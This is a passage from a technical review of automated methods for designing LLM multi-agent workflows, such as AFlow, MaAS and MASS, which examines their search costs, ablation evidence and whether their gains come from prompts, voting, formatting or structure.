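Few papers report enough data for these calculations. *PACE* (2026) pools nine studies of multi-agent systems but has cost ratios from only one, the audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues. The median system in that audit cost 1.6 times as much as self-consistency, and the audit's "up to 10x" is the upper end. *SelfSearch* states that its cost figures exclude the search.

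A usable report would give:

- the tokens for the search, with input, cached input and output counted separately for the optimizer and the executor;
- the same counts for running the finished system, and the number of queries they cover;
- both costs for the baselines, including a plain call and self-consistency;
- the price list and its date, so that readers can recalculate everything at current prices;
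- the cost of failed candidates and failed searches;
- the hours people spent on operators, prompts, graders and labelled examples.

Failures are common enough to raise the cost of a working design. In AFlow's MATH log, at least three rounds scored zero, probably because the new code crashed or its output was unreadable. Whole searches fail too. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other agents, found that they frequently used up their time limit, and a timeout mid-evaluation discarded all their predictions and left an empty submission. If one AFlow search in three produced nothing usable, a working design would cost $33.75 on average, and the break-even point against debate would rise from 2,140 to about 3,200 queries.

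Human effort is harder to count. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe AFlow's operators as human-designed, but no cost table includes the time spent writing them. Debate needs no search, but people had to design it too. *MetaGen* (2026), a method that adapts agents' roles as they work, reports human authoring separately from tokens by plotting accuracy against the amount of hand-written prompt text. Prompt length is easy to check, but it is a crude measure because a short prompt can take a day to get right.

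On a new task, the labelled examples may cost more than the search itself. AFlow needed 119 MATH problems with known answers. If a person took five minutes to write and check each one, the set would take about ten hours. At $10 an hour, the rate Zhang, Xiang and colleagues paid annotators in another experiment, the set would cost about $100, more than four times the $22.50 cost of the search.

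## Which part of a design produces the gain

A search produces a complete design, and a benchmark score measures all its parts together. AFlow's best workflow for MATH runs a Python program, writes several solutions, picks one and puts the answer in a box, using prompts that the optimizer wrote. In 2024, with GPT-4o-mini, it scored 7.6 points above a plain model call. The search may have arranged these steps well, but a person could have added most of them to a plain call in an afternoon. To find the cause of the gain, an experiment has to change one part and keep the rest the same.

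| Possible cause of the gain | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Voting over samples | Give a plain prompt the same number of samples and a vote |
| Running code | Take the interpreter out of the workflow, or give the baseline one |
| Better prompts | Keep the structure and restore the default prompts, or use the searched prompt in a plain call |
| Answer formatting | Add the workflow's formatting step to the baseline |
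| Operators that people wrote | Search without them, or combine them at random |

Removing one part at a time can mislead if two parts fix the same errors. Suppose a plain call scores 60, better prompts alone raise it to 68, a better structure alone raises it to 66, and both together reach 70. Removing the prompts from the full design lowers the score by only 4 points, although adding them to the plain call raises it by 8. Separating the effects of the two parts requires all four scores, and few papers report them.

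### AFlow without its operators

On GSM8K, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues removed AFlow's ready-made operators, so the optimizer could only write prompts and connect the model calls in code. The resulting workflow scored 93.1%, against 93.5% for the full method and 92.7% for five-sample self-consistency. Both differences are about four problems out of 1,055, too few to show whether the operators matter for the final score.

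The workflow that emerged solves each problem three times: by algebra, with a diagram or another method, and by estimation followed by refinement. A fourth call compares the solutions and selects an answer. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues present this as a voting structure that AFlow developed independently. But AFlow's standard instructions to the optimizer recommend an "ensemble" and explain that this means generating several answers and then voting or checking the majority. If the team kept these instructions for the test, it removed the voting operator and left the idea in place. (A strong optimizer would also know about voting from its training data.)

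AFlow's search log for MATH is a rough substitute for the missing tests. Round 2 raised the search score from 48.7 to 52.4, more than half of the total gain, by adding a Python program and a prompt that asks for a boxed answer. Because both changes came in the same edit, the log can't be used to separate the effect of code from that of formatting. Voting in round 3 added 0.3 points. In round 5, a more detailed solution prompt and a new selection step added 2.4, bringing the score to 55.1. But when the optimizer later proposed the same change to the same parent, in the same words, that version scored 53.8, and a nearly identical proposal scored 50.4.

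Formatting probably matters more on HotpotQA, where F1 penalises extra words. If the reference answer is a two-word name and the system gives it inside an eight-word sentence, recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, so F1 is 0.4. AFlow's HotpotQA workflow collects three answers, picks one and then makes another call to strip everything but the answer. It leads self-consistency by 4.6 points. The self-consistency baseline didn't have that last call, so some or all of the lead could come from shorter answers.

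### MaAS with parts removed

Zhang, Niu and colleagues removed three parts of MaAS in turn, again with GPT-4o-mini: the textual updates, in which a language model rewrites the operators during training; the early exit; and the penalty for expensive systems. The table gives costs in tenths of a cent per query.

| Version | HumanEval | Cost | MATH subset | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MaAS | 92.85 | 1.01 | 51.82 | 0.86 |
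| No textual updates | 90.17 | 0.09 | 48.23 | 0.84 |
| No early exit | 91.44 | 1.67 | 51.53 | 1.04 |
| No cost penalty | 92.94 | 1.38 | 51.19 | 1.28 |

The early exit and the cost penalty mainly save money. Without them accuracy moved by less than two points, while the cost per query rose by 21% to 65%. (The 0.09 is probably a misprint for 0.9, since the same change hardly affected the cost on MATH.)

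Textual updates account for 46% of MaAS's gain over a plain call on HumanEval and 65% on MATH. Without them, MaAS scored 48.23 on MATH, about the same as self-consistency (47.91). With 486 test problems, the 3.6-point drop from removing them could still be chance, but removing them also lowered the score on HumanEval. These updates can change an operator's prompt, temperature or internal steps, so the test doesn't separate the effect of prompts from that of structure. The paper also doesn't test a random controller with fully updated operators, which would measure how much MaAS gains from its main idea, the learned choice of operators.

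### Prompts and structure measured separately

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, studied the two factors directly, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a prompt optimiser called MIPRO, which collects worked examples from the model's own correct answers, drafts several instructions and searches for the best combination of instruction and examples. On MATH, they used it on a single chain-of-thought agent, which they compared with self-consistency, self-refinement and debate at equal token use. Optimising the prompt gave more accuracy per token than adding agents with default prompts. Voting over samples from the optimised agent raised accuracy further, while the designs with default prompts levelled off much earlier.

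They turned this finding into a search method, MASS, with three stages:

1. Optimise the prompts of a single agent, then those of each building block (voting, reflection, debate, summarising, running code) at its smallest size.
2. Try ten arrangements of these blocks, favouring the ones that helped most in stage 1.
3. Optimise all the prompts in the best arrangement together.

Stage 2 rarely has many useful blocks to arrange. On HotpotQA only debate raised the score, by about 3%, and the other blocks left it unchanged or lowered it. The method weights each block by its score relative to the single agent, using a softmax with a temperature of 0.05. A block that improves the score by 3% therefore gets about 1.8 times the weight of a block that changes nothing (e<sup>0.03/0.05</sup>).

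Averaged over eight tasks, the best single block after stage 1 scored about 6 points above the prompt-optimised single agent. Stage 2 added about 3 points and stage 3 about 2. The 6-point gain is not purely a prompt effect, because moving from one agent to a block also changes the structure, and on the programming tasks the block may run code. The final average was 78.8, against 65.3 for chain of thought, so optimising the prompts of a single agent accounts for only 2 or 3 points of the 13.5-point gain.

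MASS's final design for MATH generates nine parallel answers and picks the most consistent one, which is essentially nine-sample self-consistency. It scored 84.7, while the self-consistency baseline with default prompts scored 77.3. For DROP, MASS used five parallel answers and scored 90.5, while self-consistency with nine scored 74.1. MASS's structure is the same or smaller in these comparisons, so the gain has to come from its prompts, including their worked examples. The MATH lead is about seven problems out of 100 and could be chance, but the 16-point lead on 200 DROP questions is too large to be chance.

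Even the DROP gain may come partly from formatting, because worked examples show the model how short an answer should be. In the same tests, AFlow scored 88.9 on DROP, while the five methods without prompt tuning, including ADAS, scored between 70.6 and 74.1. AFlow's optimizer receives logs of wrong answers next to the correct ones, and Zhou and colleagues attribute part of AFlow's success to these logs, which let it correct formatting errors in its prompts.

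### Combining human operators at random

*Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) tests the operators and the search algorithm together. It splits four handcrafted designs (chain of thought, self-consistency, self-refinement and debate) into ready-made pieces of code, such as "write five answers", "criticise and revise" and "take the majority", and adds one new piece. A small set of rules determines which pieces fit together. For instance, a piece that produces five answers can come only before one that accepts several. "Write five answers" followed by "take the majority" is self-consistency, and longer chains give new designs.

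This method draws chains at random, without a language model proposing designs. It makes sure that every piece is tried and keeps the chain with the best score on about 160 search problems. It outperformed earlier automatic methods on four of five test sets, which covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and general knowledge. Singh and colleagues also tried more sophisticated ways to choose the next chain, including the tree search that AFlow uses, and found no improvement. ADAS, by comparison, produced invalid programs in more than 20% of its attempts.

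On these tasks, most of the gain comes from the human-written pieces, and a model that writes code improves little on randomly recombining them. This might not hold where the right design needs a piece that isn't among them.

### What the generated designs contain

Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 final AFlow workflows from their 2026 audit, found with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B on five datasets. Seven of the workflows send one prompt to the backbone three times and combine the answers, and four of those seven scored below five-sample self-consistency. The researchers call this structure functionally identical to self-consistency, which is nearly right, but it uses three samples instead of five, and AFlow's voting operator asks the model to pick a solution instead of counting answers. The audit gave AFlow only three operators, so there were few other designs to find.

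In MaAS, with GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, 74.2% of the controller's activations were plain calls, and the average query took 1.4 model calls. On GPQA-Diamond the activations were spread fairly evenly over the six options, from 11% to 24%, with 6.0 calls per query. The training rule explains both patterns. For each training query, MaAS samples four systems and gives system *k* the weight

$$m_k = \frac{\text{correct}_k}{\sum_i \text{correct}_i} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{cost}_k}{\sum_i \text{cost}_i}$$

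where correct<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one system is right, it gets the whole first term and stands out. If all four are right, each gets 0.25 and only cost separates them. With a strong backbone the second case is common, so the controller learns to be cheap where costs differ a lot and learns almost nothing where they don't.

A single chain-of-thought call did almost as well as self-consistency on BrowseComp-Plus, so it was reasonable for MaAS to choose plain calls, the cheapest option, though Jwalapuram and colleagues treat this as a failure. The result is still bad for MaAS as a method, since the user pays for a search to learn that one call is enough.

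The audit properly tested DyLAN's roles by replacing them. DyLAN's team on GPQA-Diamond normally consists of a general assistant, a physicist, a chemist and a biologist. With GPT-4o, this team scored 53.4, and a team of four identical assistants scored 54.4. That gap is about two questions, so the roles had no measurable effect. One reason is that the agents had little to discuss, because they agreed unanimously at once in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5.

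The evidence on MAS-Zero is weaker. Its verifier chooses among nine candidate answers, four from standard designs and five from later rounds of search. With GPT-4o it chose the first candidate, a plain chain of thought, more than 45% of the time, and with either model it chose answers from the five later rounds less than 15% of the time in total. Jwalapuram and colleagues infer a bias towards early positions. But the order never changed, so the verifier may instead have favoured simple answers, or picked the first of several that agreed. Shuffling the candidates would distinguish these explanations.

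Structure can still matter. The expert-built system for the audit's stock-trading task beat self-consistency by a wide margin with GPT-5. But that design combines several changes. The calculator agents receive only the data they need, each subtask has its own prompt, and ordinary Python compares the final dates. The audit includes no version with one of these removed, so it is unclear which of them produced the gain.

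### One model in every role

Xu and colleagues ask whether the number of agents matters at all when they share a backbone. Their argument concerns a workflow whose agents differ only in their prompts, tools and place in the order. One model can play each role in turn, receiving at every step the same prompt and the same context that the separate agent would have received. Both arrangements then query the same model with the same input at every step, so by induction they produce the same distribution of transcripts. The proposition has three conditions:

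- Each tool returns the same result for the same input.
- The choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and the tool results.
- The model generates text deterministically, or both arrangements share the same random draws.

As mathematics this is almost a truism, because the copy makes the same calls as the original. The practical version is more interesting. It keeps a single conversation, adds each role's instructions as a new message and never drops the earlier ones. A role can then read everything the previous roles wrote, which it often couldn't do in the original workflow. The proposition doesn't cover that case, so only an experiment can show the effect. These are the 2026 results with GPT-4o-mini:

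| Workflow | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH subset | HotpotQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow, separate calls | 90.1 | 78.8 | 93.6 | 55.6 | 72.1 | 83.1 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 91.1 | 78.8 | 92.9 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 81.1 |
| OneFlow, separate calls | 91.6 | 81.1 | 93.0 | 53.4 | 73.5 | 81.1 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 92.1 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 81.7 |

OneFlow's scores did not drop in a single conversation. Its HotpotQA result is not really a test, because the token counts are identical in both versions and the workflow is very probably just one call. AFlow's scores fell on four benchmarks, with the largest drop, 3.7 points, on HotpotQA. Voting is a plausible cause. Separate samples are independent, but in a shared conversation the model reads its first answer before writing the second and tends to repeat it.

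A shared history can also help, such as when a repair step can see earlier attempts. With the open model Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval, AFlow's workflow scored 86.8 with separate agents and 90.5 when run in one conversation, a difference of about five problems. On TravelPlanner, a planning benchmark with tools, the single model matched the success rates of the original workflows. So for most of these workflows the gain comes from the sequence of steps, and separate agents add little or nothing.

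The argument fails in three situations. One is when a workflow mixes models, since no single model can reproduce another's answers. Xu and colleagues used AFlow to design workflows that combine GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These beat the best single-model workflow by less than half a point on HotpotQA and MATH, and trailed it by 2 to 5 points on HumanEval, MBPP and DROP. Xu and colleagues ran only one search per benchmark, so these results are weak evidence of what a well-chosen mixture could do.

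Separate contexts are another source of gain. In the stock-trading task, the extractor agents search the full price data, but each calculator agent receives only the short extract it needs. A single conversation would carry all the price data into every calculation. Giving one model each extract in a fresh call would avoid this, but it would recreate the original workflow. Xu and colleagues suggest summarising old messages to keep the conversation short, and say that the proposition still applies if the order of agents stays the same. That claim seems too strong, because a model that reads a summary may write something different from one that reads the full text.

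The last source of gain is parallel work. Nine independent samples can run at the same time, but a single conversation has to produce nine answers one after another, so the user waits longer even if the accuracy is the same.

### Is rediscovery worth paying for?

Defenders of automated design can accept most of this and still argue that search saves experts' time. A user with a new task may not know that voting suits mathematics and testing suits programs, and a search can discover this unaided. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues make this case for MBPP, where one of AFlow's workflows closely resembles AlphaCodium, a programming workflow that people designed, and they count the resemblance as a success.

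The reply is fair, but it changes the baseline. If the search will probably find a known design, it should be compared with trying the known designs on the same search problems and keeping the best. For MATH with GPT-4o-mini, running both self-consistency and debate once on AFlow's 119 search problems would cost about $2 at the prices measured in 2025 and 2026, while AFlow's search cost $22.50. When Lu and colleagues chose their handcrafted baseline this way, the searched strategies were barely more accurate, although they were cheaper to run.

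A paper would need more than a higher score to show that a search has found something new. The design should contain a step or connection that can't be built from the supplied operators, and the rules of *Grammar Search* can be used to check this mechanically in simple cases. Removing the new part should lower the score on fresh problems when the prompts, tools and budget stay the same. Independent searches should find the part again, since a single run may have succeeded by luck. The design should beat the best random combination of the old operators with equally well-tuned prompts. Adding the new part to a handcrafted agent should also produce a gain.
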